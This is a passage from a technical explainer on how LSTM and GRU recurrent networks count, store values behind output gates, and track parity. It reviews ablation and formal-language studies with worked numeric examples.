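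| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | Correct up to n = 100. Beyond that, it also accepts an extra b, and above n = 120 it rejects the right string. | Accepts 9 a's, 10 b's and 12 c's. Rejects the right string when n is above 63. |

They also tested each network on 1,000 random strings in which the number of each letter was within two of a common n. The LSTM classified 100% of the strings correctly for aⁿbⁿ and 98.6% for aⁿbⁿcⁿ, compared with 87.0% and 86.9% for the GRU. The test for aⁿbⁿ only went up to about n = 200, and this LSTM began to fail after 256, so the perfect score doesn't mean that it had learned the full language.

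Weiss and colleagues then plotted the states. On a string of 1,000 a's and 1,000 b's, the LSTM's cell state clearly counted up and then down, even though the network got the string wrong. The LSTM trained on aⁿbⁿcⁿ had two counting units, as the counter machine does. The GRU's state showed no such clear pattern.

A plot alone can't show that the network uses the total, but the network's errors suggest that it does. Weiss and colleagues attribute them to gates that do not fully saturate, so that a unit might go up by 0.99 for each a and down by only 0.98 for each b, leaving 0.01n after n of each. At n = 100 the remainder is about 1, which one extra b would cancel. The LSTM failed in this way, rejecting the right string and accepting the one with an extra b. The real mismatch must have been smaller, probably around 0.002 per pair if the network tolerates an error of half a step. A network that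 held the count somewhere else would have no obvious reason to fail like this, so I take the errors as fairly good evidence that the LSTM's decision depends on the total in c.

### Why a GRU cannot count without limit

A GRU updates its single state by

$$h_t = z_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t) \odot \tilde{h}_t$$

where the gate z lies between 0 and 1 and the candidate $\tilde{h}$ lies between −1 and 1. The two shares always add up to 1, so each new value is an average of the old value and the candidate. An average can't lie outside the values that go into it, so a state that starts at 0 never leaves the range from −1 to 1.

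To add 1, a unit must keep all of the old value and also let in all of the new one. A GRU can't do this because a single gate, z, controls both. When z saturates, the unit either keeps its old value or replaces it, as an LSTM's cell state would if the strong form were true. In this respect, the strong form describes a GRU with saturated gates better than it describes an LSTM.

A GRU can still count a little with intermediate gate values. For example, it could halve a value for each "a" in the input by setting z to 0.5 and the candidate to 0. But it couldn't count back down by doubling, because z can't exceed 1, and Weiss and colleagues note that it would need another counter for that. With finite precision, it would also run out of distinguishable values.

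The averaging prevents unbounded counting, not the lack of a separate cell state. Weiss and colleagues point out that an LSTM loses its unbounded counter if we tie its gates so that i = 1 − f, even though it still has both c and h. A simple RNN can count with its one state vector if we replace tanh with a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to 0. It uses one unit to count additions and another to count subtractions, then compares them. So an unbounded counter needs a value that the network can add to without squashing it.

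### Counting in a bounded state

In practice, a bounded state can hold larger counts than Weiss and colleagues' GRU results suggest. In *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata*, Merrill (2019) trained networks with two units to predict the next symbol in strings of the form aⁿbⁿ followed by a closing symbol. The networks trained on n from 5 to 1,000 and were tested on n from 2,000 to 2,200. The simple RNN, the GRU and the LSTM all predicted the closing symbol correctly every time, and each got at least 99.9% of symbols right overall. Merrill suggests that networks learn more easily from predicting every symbol than from giving a single accept-or-reject answer.

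A test string has more than 4,000 symbols, so a network could predict the closing symbol a few b's too early and still score 99.9%. Even so, the simple RNN and the GRU must have tracked counts in the thousands to within a few units, using numbers between −1 and 1.

Merrill then added random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, to each network's state at every step (to c in the LSTM and to h in the others). The simple RNN fell to 49.9% of symbols correct and the GRU to 53.9%, while the LSTM stayed at 99.9%. Most of this gap is probably due to the spacing between counts. If a single unit has to fit 2,000 counts between −1 and 1, neighbouring counts are about 0.001 apart, a hundredth of the noise's standard deviation, whereas the LSTM can space them nearly 1 apart.

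Small counts are easier to store in a bounded state. Dräger (2026), in *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models*, trained five simple RNNs with 128 units to output a sequence of eight symbols two, three or four times and then stop. The hidden state encoded how many outputs were left, and states with the same number left were close together whichever instruction the network had received. To test whether this encoding controls when the network stops, Dräger shifted the hidden state at the boundary between two copies towards the state the network would have with one fewer copy to go. In 94.4% of new sequences, the network stopped one copy early and got every remaining symbol right.

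These counts never exceeded 32 outputs, and the network had no cell state. An LSTM could presumably hold a count this small in h as well, so good performance on short strings doesn't show that it counts in c. The long strings are more informative.

A useful LSTM experiment, modeled on Dräger's intervention, would add 1 to the counting unit's c partway through the b's and test whether the network then requires one more b. The LSTM studies here relied on plots and error patterns, which are weaker evidence than an edit with a predictable effect.

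### How many different values the cell state can hold

Merrill also works out how much an LSTM can remember. He considers multiplying all of a network's weights by larger and larger numbers. In the limit, every gate is 0 or 1 and every candidate is −1 or 1. He then counts how many different values the state can take after n symbols, and calls this number the network's state complexity.

In this limit, a unit of a simple RNN has two possible values and a GRU unit has at most three (−1, 0 and 1), however long the string is. An LSTM unit can reach at most two new values at each step, one above its previous maximum and one below its previous minimum. If it starts at 0, it has at most 2n + 1 possible values after n symbols. A cell state with k units therefore has at most

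$$(2n + 1)^k$$

possible values, which grows in proportion to nᵏ for long strings.

This lets the LSTM recognise more than the simple RNN and the GRU, which in the limit recognise only what a machine without counters can. It also limits how many strings the LSTM's cell state can distinguish. There are 2ⁿ strings of n symbols when each symbol is an a or a b, and 2ⁿ eventually exceeds nᵏ for any fixed k. With ten units and 100 symbols, the cell state has about 10²³ possible values, but there are about 10³⁰ strings, so many different strings must leave the cell state with the same value.

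So an LSTM in this limit can't copy or reverse an arbitrary long string, or check whether the second half of a string is the first half in reverse. Weiss and colleagues use the same argument to prove the corresponding result for their counter machines. More generally, Merrill shows that such an LSTM recognises only languages for which about log n bits of memory are enough. That much memory can hold several totals, but not a full record of the input.

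The limit is an idealisation, and Merrill's results for the GRU show that trained networks can depart from it when there is no noise. It still gives a more specific picture of "long-term memory" than the textbooks do. With saturated gates, c can hold a few totals of any size, but not everything that went into them.

### Nested brackets

The count in aⁿbⁿ rises and then falls, but in a bracket sequence such as "(()())" it can change direction any number of times. In *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019) trained small networks to predict which brackets could come next at each point in a sequence. One task used a single type of bracket. Two others used two and six types respectively, and the network had to balance each type separately, regardless of how the types were nested. In the hardest task, two types had to nest properly, so "([])" was allowed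 but "([)]" was not.

The networks had between three and eight units and trained on sequences of up to 50 brackets. The table gives the median share of sequences with no mistakes, over ten runs, for sequences of 52 to 100 brackets:

| Task | LSTM | GRU | Simple RNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| One type | 100% | 84.4% | 7.2% |
| Two types, balanced separately | 99.4% | 93.1% | 2.8% |
| Six types, balanced separately | 98.1% | 85.1% | 0.15% |
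| Two types, properly nested | 0.2% | 0.05% | 0.01% |

Suzgun and colleagues trained an eight-unit LSTM on six types of bracket and found that six units of the cell state closely followed the number of open brackets of each type. They also found that a one-unit LSTM could learn the task with one type, and a two-unit LSTM could learn it with two types balanced separately.

Every network failed at proper nesting, because a count doesn't record the order in which brackets were opened. After "([" and after "[(", one bracket of each type is open, so the counts are the same, but the next closing bracket has to be "]" in the first case and ")" in the second. The network therefore has to keep the order somewhere else. Computer scientists would use a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first to come off. The LSTMs did not learn anything equivalent in this experiment. Even on sequences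 as short as those in training, their median was 31.3%.

### Why trained counters fail on long inputs

An LSTM that does well on short sequences of brackets may not have learned to count exactly. In *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022) trained ten one-unit LSTMs on sequences of up to 50 brackets of a single type. All ten were nearly perfect on sequences of up to 100 brackets, but none got a single sequence of 1,000 right. The first mistake came after about 917 brackets on average, compared with 472 for GRUs.

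To find out how the counters fail, El-Naggar and colleagues tested the LSTMs on simple sequences, such as 500 opening brackets followed by 500 closing ones. Most of the LSTMs made their first mistake shortly before the final bracket. Their counts had reached zero too early, so each closing bracket must have subtracted more than an opening bracket had added.

A slightly leaky forget gate would have this effect. Suppose the input gate and the candidate are perfect, but the forget gate is 0.999. After 500 opening brackets the total is about 394, and it reaches zero after only about 332 closing brackets. With ten of each, the total is off by only about 0.1, and the network would probably still give the right answer. El-Naggar and colleagues did find that the LSTMs did better on shallower sequences.

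The same leak would do little harm to a single stored bit, which only has to keep its sign. Counting therefore needs much more precise gates than storing a bit, and a network can be good at one and poor at the other. El-Naggar and colleagues looked briefly for saturation and found it in only a few of their networks.

More training doesn't seem to be a practical solution. LSTMs with a lower loss (the measure of error that training minimises) tended to fail later, but the loss fell more and more slowly as training went on. Suzgun, Belinkov and Shieber had found that networks with similar losses could differ in how far they generalised. Extra units made their results more stable but did not necessarily extend the range. When they gave a 36-unit LSTM 1,000 a's and 1,000 b's, it predicted the end of the string three b's too early.

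Lan and colleagues argue that the training objective is at fault. They trained LSTMs of the same size as their hand-built network in 3,360 configurations, varying the amount of data, the starting weights and the standard methods for preventing overfitting. The network that did best on the validation data had trained on strings up to n = 21 and was correct up to n = 72. From n = 73, it accepted strings with one b too few. One of its cells had learned to count, but the count dropped slightly below zero towards the end of the string.

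This network and the exact one had the same loss on the training data to three significant figures, 0.358. A small drift adds little loss on short strings, so training to reduce the loss does almost nothing to remove it. Common penalties on large weights also favour the trained network, because the exact counter needs large weights to saturate its gates. With the mildest penalty on squared weights that Lan and colleagues report, the lowest total of loss and penalty they found was about 37,200 near the exact network and about 42 near the trained one.

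The exact network did score better under a different objective, minimum description length, which adds the bits needed to write down the weights to the bits needed to encode the data. A whole number like 127 takes few bits, whereas a fraction with many digits takes a lot. The exact network scored about 3,920 and the trained one about 5,880, where lower is better. Lan and colleagues examined only weights close to those of a few networks, so other solutions could score even better.

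Gradient descent can't minimize this objective, because the number of bits jumps as the weights change. *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) used an evolutionary search instead and found networks with explicit counters, though they were not LSTMs. For LSTMs, the Kalman-filter run that reached n = 10,000 shows that a different training method can produce a far more precise counter. The drift seems to come mostly from the training method, since the hand-built LSTM has the same kind of cell state and counts without error.

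## The output gate and what is lost when the two states are merged

In the counting network that Lan and colleagues built by hand, one unit's cell state c rises to 1,000 while its hidden state h stays at 0. This is possible because h is the squashed cell state multiplied by the output gate o. When o is near 1, h is a squashed copy of c, and the two states carry much the same information. When o is near 0, h is near 0 whatever c contains. Some agents that plan in the puzzle game Sokoban use tanh for this gate instead of the sigmoid, so it can also reverse a value's sign. Any division of work between the two states therefore depends heavily on the output gates. To test how much the division helps, researchers can remove the output gate or train a network that carries only one vector, such as a GRU.

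### Holding a value behind a closed gate

Suppose an agent walks down a corridor. A sign at the entrance tells it whether to turn left or right at the far end, and nothing repeats the instruction along the way. One LSTM unit can hold the instruction, with 1 for left and −1 for right:

| Step | Observation | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | Output gate | c | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
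| 1 | "Left" sign | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Corridor | 1 | 0 | any | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Corridor | 1 | 0 | any | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Junction | 1 | 0 | any | 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 5 | "Right" sign, next corridor | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The unit writes the instruction at step 1, holds it for two steps and outputs it at the junction at step 4. A probe on this unit's h would not detect the instruction until then. The cell state only keeps or replaces its value, so this unit fits even the strong form's description of c.

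The tutorial *Understanding LSTM* (2019) explains that without an output gate, the same outgoing weight would have to both pass on the stored value and block it. Some evidence suggests that trained networks open and close these gates. Karpathy and colleagues found no cell in their character-level LSTMs whose output gate was consistently open or consistently closed. Above the first layer, most gates were frequently close to 0 or 1, so the output gates there probably switched between the two. But these statistics don't show when the gates closed. To confirm that a unit hides a value while storing it, we would need to record its output gate (o) and cell state (c) together during that time.

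### Hidden values and their own gates

In the corridor, every change in the gates follows from something the agent observes. A task is harder when the stored value itself should determine what happens next. The gates depend on the current input and the previous h. While the output gate is closed, h is 0, so the gates receive the same input from this unit whether it holds "left" or "right". The value therefore can't affect whether the network keeps, overwrites or releases it.

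A closed output gate interferes with timing. Suppose a unit should count 50 steps and then open its output gate. While the gate is closed, it can't receive the count that should open it. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, trace the usual solution to Gers and Schmidhuber, who argued in 2000 that a cell must control its gates directly for the network to learn precise timings. Before that, a cell could influence its gates only through an open output gate.

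An ordinary LSTM has ways around the problem. The output gate could stay slightly open, at 0.01, while a feedback weight of 500 amplifies the small output into a strong signal for the gates. Or the output gate could stay open while the output layer gives this unit a weight of zero, so that the value reaches the gates without affecting the prediction. Neither method recovers the size of a large value, though, because tanh(49) and tanh(50) are practically identical.

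Gers and Schmidhuber's repair was the peephole connection, which feeds each unit's cell state directly into its own gates:

$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + p_f \odot c_{t-1} + b_f)$$
$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + p_i \odot c_{t-1} + b_i)$$
$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + p_o \odot c_t + b_o)$$

Each p is a vector with one weight per unit. The output gate uses the new cell state, because the network computes this gate after updating c.

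For example, a unit might count up from 0 by 1 at each step, with an output gate that has a peephole weight of 10, a bias of −495 and all other inputs set to zero. The gate's total input is −5 at a count of 49 and +5 at 50, so its value rises from 0.007 to 0.993. The hidden state therefore jumps from almost 0 to almost 1 when the count reaches 50. Without the peephole, the hidden state would be the same at both counts, about 0 with the gate closed and about 1 with it open.

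Gers, Schraudolph and Schmidhuber (2002), in *Learning Precise Timing with LSTM Recurrent Networks*, showed that an LSTM with peepholes can learn to distinguish spikes 49 steps apart from spikes 50 steps apart, without shorter training examples. It also learned to generate steady streams of precisely timed spikes with no external resets.

Most tasks seem to need peepholes much less. *RUDDER* (2018), a paper on reinforcement learning, recounts earlier work by the same group that found them useful for time series but not for language, biological sequences or meta-learning (learning how to learn). Greff and colleagues removed peepholes from LSTMs for speech, handwriting and music, and average performance did not change significantly on any of the three. The best single handwriting result, with 9.26% of characters wrong, came from a network without peepholes. So either these networks rarely hide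 a value completely or the values they hide rarely need to control a gate, but the ablation doesn't show which.

The 1997 LSTM gave its gates a different extra input, the previous values of all the gates, which Greff and colleagues call full gate recurrence. These values could indicate that the output gate had been closed, but not what the cell state contained. When Greff and colleagues restored these connections, results did not change significantly on speech or handwriting and got worse on music.

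Peepholes also have a weakness that follows from the equations. The cell state has no upper limit, so a large value can swamp everything else a gate receives. If c reaches 50 and the peephole weight is only 0.5, the peephole contributes 25 to the gate's input, and ordinary inputs can no longer move the gate. A 2021 modification called Working Memory Connections passes the cell state through a learned projection and a squashing function first. With tanh as that function, the input gate becomes

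$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + \tanh(V_i c_{t-1}) + b_i)$$

and the other gates change in the same way, except that the output gate again uses the new cell state. V is a matrix of weights, so one unit's cell state can now affect another unit's gates without passing through h.

Working Memory Connections reportedly improve on the plain LSTM, especially on longer sequences, whereas earlier direct connections from the cell brought no consistent gain. This suggests that some networks benefit when their gates have access to c. However, the bounded connection can shift a gate's input by at most 1 in either direction, which would move a gate at 0.5 only to about 0.27 or 0.73. The timing unit above needed a shift of 10 between one step and the next, so it would also need input from elsewhere in the network.

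### The three uses of the hidden state

The hidden state feeds the next step's gates and candidate as well as the output layer or, in a stack, the layer above. But each unit has only one output gate, and its setting applies to every destination. If the next step's gates need a value that would disturb the current prediction, the output gate can't send it to them and withhold it from the output layer, so the weights at each destination have to determine how much effect the value has there.

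The standard LSTM also gives c and h the same length, though the division of work does not require it. Sak, Senior and Beaufays (2014), in *Long Short-Term Memory Based Recurrent Neural Network Architectures*, set the two lengths separately by adding a projection layer:

$$h_t = P\,(o_t \odot \tanh(c_t))$$

P is a matrix with fewer rows than columns. In one of their networks, it compressed the outputs of 1,024 cells into a hidden state of 256 numbers. Only these 256 numbers went to the output layer and, through the feedback path, to the next step.

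A standard LSTM with 512 cells has 4 × 512 × 512 feedback weights, or about 1.05 million. A projected network with twice as many cells and half as large a hidden state has the same number (4 × 1,024 × 256), plus about 0.26 million weights in P. But its output layer receives 256 numbers instead of 512, which saves about 0.51 million weights in a task with 2,000 output classes. In total, the projected network has about 2.0 million weights and the standard one about 2.2 million.

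Sak and colleagues compared the two on Google voice search, training them on about 1,900 hours of speech. The networks labeled short slices of sound with the speech unit they belonged to. The projected network was clearly more accurate than the standard one. At least on this task, it was better to use the weights for more storage than for a wider feedback path.

This is fairly good evidence that a network can use more room for what it keeps than for what it passes on. Part of the cell state also stays out of h even when every output gate is open, because a matrix that turns 1,024 numbers into 256 discards at least 768 independent directions. The gates were less cut off from the cell state than this suggests, because Sak and colleagues' networks had peepholes, which let each cell influence its own gates.

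Sak and colleagues also tried a second projection that went only to the output layer. This partly separates the uses of h, because the network can send information to the output layer without also feeding it back to the gates. Networks with both projections generally did better than those with only the first, except in the experiment with 2,000 classes, where the learning rate was too low.

### One vector for both jobs

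The GRU merges the two states. In the notation used for its update in the discussion of counting, its equations are:

$$z_t = \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1} + b_z)$$
$$r_t = \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1} + b_r)$$
$$\tilde{h}_t = \tanh(W_h x_t + U_h (r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + b_h)$$
$$h_t = z_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t) \odot \tilde{h}_t$$

The update gate, z, sets how much of the old state to keep. The reset gate, r, sets how much of the old state goes into the candidate. There is no output gate, so the network both stores and exposes h. The reset gate can keep a value in h out of the candidate, but the output layer, the next layer and both gates always receive all of h.

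A GRU unit can handle the corridor too. It sets z to 0 at the sign, which writes 1 for left or −1 for right, and then sets z to 1 until the next sign. But the instruction is visible throughout. This gives the GRU one advantage over the LSTM, because a stored value can always influence its own gates without a peephole.

An output gate is a convenient way to delay a value's effect, but not the only one. The output layer can also keep the agent from turning too early while the instruction is visible. Suppose another unit signals the junction. The output layer gives "forward" a score of 10 in the corridor and 0 at the junction, "left" a score of 5 times the stored value, and "right" a score of −5 times the stored value. If the stored value is 1, "forward" beats "left" by 10 to 5 in the corridor, and "left" beats "forward" by 5 to 0 at the junction, so the agent turns at the right moment.

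What a GRU gives up is harder to pin down, because it differs from an LSTM in several respects:

| Design | Vectors carried forward | Can a kept value stay hidden? | Can the network keep all of the old value and still add to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | c and h | Yes | Yes |
| LSTM with o fixed at 1 | In effect only c, since h = tanh(c) | No | Yes |
| LSTM with f = 1 − i | c and h | Yes | No |
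| GRU | h | Only from the candidate | No |

The last column shows what keeps a GRU from counting without limit. The second row is more useful for studying the division of work, because there the two states are merged and the rest of the network is unchanged. If the output gate is always fully open, we can calculate h from c, so h adds no information.

### Comparisons on text

Karpathy and colleagues trained LSTMs, GRUs and simple RNNs on *War and Peace* and the Linux kernel code. They adjusted the number of units so that the three types had nearly the same number of parameters. The table gives the test loss for the best of one, two or three layers at each size (lower is better):

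| Text | Approximate parameters | LSTM | GRU | Simple RNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *War and Peace* | 50,000 | 1.442 | 1.373 | 1.396 |
| | 130,000 | 1.227 | 1.226 | 1.277 |
| | 400,000 | 1.137 | 1.138 | 1.239 |
| | 1.3 million | 1.082 | 1.077 | not trained |
| Linux kernel | 50,000 | 1.331 | 1.298 | 1.371 |
| | 130,000 | 1.128 | 1.125 | 1.120 |
| | 400,000 | 0.972 | 0.991 | 1.116 |
| | 1.3 million | 0.840 | 0.829 | not trained |

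The LSTM and the GRU are close at every size except the smallest, where the GRU is ahead. Across all sizes and depths, the GRU had the lower loss in 15 of the 24 pairings, 11 of 12 at the two smaller sizes and 4 of 12 at the two larger ones. I wouldn't make much of this pattern, because Karpathy and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by resampling the test text, which doesn't account for how much the loss would vary if they trained the same network again.

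The two types also tended to predict the same characters, whereas the simple RNNs formed a group of their own. So two states gave no clear advantage over one in predicting this text, even though the GRU carries only a little over half as many numbers from step to step for the same number of parameters. It has three sets of weights where the LSTM has four, which allows about 15% more units, but it carries one vector instead of two.

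These GRUs may still have partly separated storing from computing between layers. In the first layer of a three-layer GRU, the update gates were rarely at the setting that keeps the old state, and the reset gates almost never let the whole old state into the candidate. Karpathy and colleagues take this as a sign that the layer barely used its previous state. The upper layers may have done most of the remembering.

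### Removing one part at a time

Comparing whole architectures can't tell us which difference matters, so Greff and colleagues changed one part of the LSTM at a time. They compared a standard LSTM with peepholes to eight variants on three tasks:

- labelling each slice of recorded speech with one of 61 speech sounds
- turning pen movements into characters
- predicting the next notes in Bach's chorales

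For each variant and task, they trained 200 networks with randomly chosen settings, such as the learning rate and the number of units, for a total of 5,400 networks including the standard LSTMs. They then compared the best 10% of each variant with the best 10% of the standard LSTMs. Because they tuned every variant separately, the results show how well a network can learn without a part, not how much a trained LSTM relies on that part.

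| Change | Speech | Handwriting | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| No output gate (o = 1) | Worse | Worse | No significant change |
| Coupled gates (f = 1 − i) | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |
| No squashing of c on the way to h | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| No forget gate (f = 1) | Worse | Worse | Worse |

Of the two main differences between an LSTM and a GRU, the coupled gates seem to do little harm on these tasks. The best single speech result came from an LSTM with coupled gates. Removing the output gate worsened results on speech and handwriting, even though the cell state kept its additive update and its separate input and forget gates. This is the best evidence here that merging the two states can hurt.

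The ablation is weaker evidence that the networks were storing values without outputting them, because removing the output gate also removes a second ability. The gate depends on the current input, so it lets the network combine that input with what it remembers by multiplying the two. A network might perform worse without this multiplication even if it never stored a value without outputting it.

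The music result could mean that the output gate isn't needed there, or that the comparison was too noisy to show a small effect. The music dataset had only 229 pieces for training, compared with 3,696 speech recordings. Greff and colleagues guess that language modelling would behave like music. Levy and colleagues' variants without an output gate provide direct evidence on this.

The squashing result helps to explain why a GRU can manage with so little between storage and output. Without the tanh, an LSTM's large cell state passes into h at full size, which Greff and colleagues suspect destabilises training. A GRU doesn't need the tanh for protection because its coupled gates keep its state between −1 and 1.

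*The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate* (2018) tested an LSTM with only the forget gate, which Greff and colleagues had not done, and found that it classified at least as accurately as a standard LSTM and often substantially better. Without an output gate, this network could not keep a stored value from reaching its output. The finding seems to conflict with the speech and handwriting results, but the tasks may explain the difference. A network that classifies a whole sequence gives one answer at the end, so a stored value has no earlier predictions to disturb. In Greff and colleagues' speech task, the network had to give an answer for every slice of sound.

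Even the GRU's partial substitute for an output gate may be unnecessary. *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate* also describes an earlier network, the minimal gated unit, which uses a single gate for both updating and resetting. This network performed about as well as a GRU while using only two-thirds as many parameters.

### Memory that has to change

Some tasks might favour the LSTM more than text prediction does. In *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a maze much like the corridor example. The agent goes through a series of corridors, each with a new left or right cue, and has to remember each cue until the junction and then replace it with the next. An episode counts as a success only if the agent gets through all the corridors.

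The LSTM agent did best overall among the five agents they first compared, which included a transformer and two agents with specially designed memories. When corridor lengths varied at random, it succeeded in at least 98% of episodes in every setting, including mazes of ten corridors up to ten steps long. When every corridor was ten steps long, its success rate fell to 69% with five corridors and 83% with ten.

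Shchendrigin and colleagues then trained a GRU and a simple RNN on the mazes with fixed corridor lengths. They tested both agents and the LSTM on mazes whose corridors differed in number and length from those in training. The simple RNN succeeded in only a few settings. The GRU handled different numbers of corridors and, to a limited extent, different lengths. The LSTM handled different lengths better than the GRU did, and this part of the test depends most on holding a cue for as long as necessary.

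The paper attributes the LSTM's advantage over the GRU to its adaptive forgetting. I don't find this convincing, because a GRU also learns when to forget. Its update gate can discard an old cue completely and write the new one in a single step. The task also doesn't require a large running total, since one bit is enough. The advantage could come from the output gate, the separate input and forget gates, the extra vector, or how well each agent's training settings suited the task.

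The advantage also didn't extend to every memory task. In a simple grid world where the agent had to remember the colour of one cube and go to it, the LSTM succeeded 52% of the time, while the transformer and the two specially designed memories always succeeded. In harder versions, with three cubes that could move to new places, all the agents failed every time. Shchendrigin and colleagues did not report the GRU's results on these tasks.

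A better test of the two states would be to train two more LSTMs on the same mazes, one with its output gate fixed at 1 and one with coupled input and forget gates. If only the first did worse than the standard LSTM on new corridor lengths, the output gate would be the likely reason for the LSTM's advantage. Recording the output gate's values in the standard LSTM would then show whether the gate closes in the corridor and opens at the junction.

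## The feedback from the hidden state into the gates

In the corridor mazes, a new sign always erases the old instruction and writes the next one, whatever the old instruction was. In some tasks, the update must depend on what is already stored. If each press of a button toggles a lamp, for example, a network that tracks the lamp must respond to the same press differently depending on whether it has stored "on" or "off". In a standard LSTM layer, stored content can change how the layer processes later inputs only through the feedback path.

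That path runs through the four U matrices, one for the candidate and one for each gate. If we set all four to zero, each unit's update becomes

$$c_t = f(x_t)\,c_{t-1} + u(x_t)$$

where u stands for the input gate times the candidate. The current input still determines f and u, but the stored value has no influence on either. Researchers call a network with this kind of update a linear recurrent network, because each input can only scale the old state and add something to it.

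### Removing the feedback in stages

Levy and colleagues retrained simplified LSTMs that remove the feedback step by step. The first variant uses the linear candidate $W_c x_t$, and the second also drops the output gate. The third keeps the linear candidate and computes every gate from the current input alone, which leaves no feedback. For comparison, they also removed the gates and the cell state, which leaves a simple RNN.

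They tried these networks on four language tasks:

- predicting the next word in the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus of English, with a medium and a large network
- answering questions about a passage, with two existing systems called BiDAF and DrQA
- parsing, which means finding the word that each word in a sentence depends on and labelling the relation
- translating from English to German

Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next word, so lower is better. A perplexity of 80 equals the uncertainty of choosing among 80 equally likely words. The other scores measure agreement with the correct answers, so higher is better.

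| Task and measure | Full LSTM | Linear candidate | Linear candidate, no output gate | No h in candidate or gates | No gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next word, medium (perplexity) | 83.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 | 83.3 | 140.9 |
| Next word, large (perplexity) | 78.8 | 76.0 | 78.5 | 82.9 | 126.1 |
| Questions, BiDAF (F1) | 77.5 | 78.2 | 77.2 | 76.6 | 73.3 |
| Questions, DrQA (F1) | 78.2 | 77.2 | 77.9 | 77.2 | 66.5 |
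| Parsing (labelled attachment) | 88.05 | 88.49 | 88.31 | 87.96 | 84.61 |
| Translation (BLEU) | 38.19 | 37.84 | 38.36 | 36.98 | 26.52 |

Taking h out of the candidate did little harm and improved next-word prediction by about three points. With the output gate removed as well, the network still performed about as well as the full LSTM on every task, which supports Greff and colleagues' guess that language modelling can do without that gate. Levy and colleagues conclude that the LSTM's performance comes mostly from the gated sum of past inputs that builds up in c, and that the simple RNN inside the LSTM contributes little.

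That conclusion is well supported for the candidate, but less so for h as a whole. In the first two variants, the previous h still feeds every remaining gate, so stored content still influences which words enter the sum and how long they stay there. Only the third variant removes this influence. Compared with the first variant, its perplexity was 2.8 points worse for the medium network and 6.9 points worse for the large one, and it lost 0.9 points in translation. In parsing and in one of the question-answering systems, the difference was small or zero. So the gates seem to use the information in h, at least when predicting the next word, although the loss from removing it is small compared with the collapse of the simple RNN.

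The rest of each system may have made up for some of the missing feedback. The parser stacks several layers that read the sentence in both directions. Levy and colleagues changed only the part of the translation system that reads the English sentence.

### What a second layer can replace

Suppose a network reads a string of a's, b's and fillers, and has to report at the end which letter came first. With feedback, the storing unit can open its input gate for a letter only while its own h is 0, so storing the first letter keeps the gate closed to later ones. Without feedback, the unit has to let in the fifth letter exactly as it let in the first.

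Adding a second layer solves the problem without either layer feeding its own h back to itself. In the first layer, one unit halves its value and adds 1 at every letter, and keeps its value on fillers. It goes from 0 to 1, then to 1.5, 1.75 and so on, and never exceeds 2. Another unit passes the current symbol to the second layer. The second layer opens its input gate only if the symbol is a letter and the first unit equals 1. Both conditions hold only at the first letter.

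This trick handles many patterns. *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (2025) recounts a 2024 proof by Sarrof and colleagues that stacks of linear recurrent layers can recognise every star-free language using multipliers that depend on the input and are never negative. The star-free languages are a large class, roughly the patterns that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise without counting in cycles. But these stacks of layers can't keep track of the lamp.

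### Parity

The lamp is an example of parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. The stored answer must flip at each 1 and stay the same at each 0.

One LSTM unit can track whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd by using feedback into the candidate. Its cell state c is −1 for even and 1 for odd, and its output gate stays at 1. On a 0, the forget gate is 1 and the input gate is 0, so c stays the same. On a 1, the forget gate is 0, the input gate is 1 and the candidate is tanh(−5h), where h is the previous hidden state. If c is 1, then h is about 0.76 and the candidate is tanh(−3.8) ≈ −1, so c becomes about −1. If c is −1, the signs reverse and c becomes about 1.

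Feedback into a gate can also compute parity. Suppose another unit uses 0 for even and 1 for odd. When the input is 1, its candidate is 1 whatever the unit holds, its forget gate is 0, and its input gate is σ(10 − 30h). If the unit holds 0, the input gate is almost fully open and c becomes 1. If it holds 1, the input gate is practically shut and c becomes 0. Levy and colleagues' first two variants could therefore solve parity in principle, but their third could not.

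To see why, consider a run of 1s in a network with no feedback. Every input is the same, so f and u are the same at every step, and

$$c_{t+1} - c_t = f\,(c_t - c_{t-1})$$

Since f can't be negative, each change in c has the same sign as the one before, or is zero. The cell state can rise or fall throughout the run, but it can't alternate. The table shows c for three settings without feedback next to the first unit above:

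| Number of 1s so far | Correct answer | With feedback | f = 0.5, u = 1 | f = 1, u = 1 | Multiplier −1, u = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | even | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | odd | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | even | −1 | 1.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | odd | 1 | 1.75 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | even | −1 | 1.875 | 4 | 0 |

With f = 0.5, 32-bit arithmetic rounds c to exactly 2 after 25 steps, and from then on the state is the same for odd and even counts. With f = 1, the unit counts the 1s, but another function then has to determine whether the total is odd. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, point out that this function's output alternates each time the count goes up by one, which makes it hard to learn, and that the count eventually grows too large for any fixed precision. In an LSTM, the squashing also hides the size of the total from the next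 layer.

Adding layers doesn't help, because once the first layer has settled, it gives the second layer the same input at every step, and the same argument then applies to the second layer. In the last column of the table, a negative multiplier avoids the problem, but a sigmoid gate can't produce one.

### Memory mixing in xLSTM

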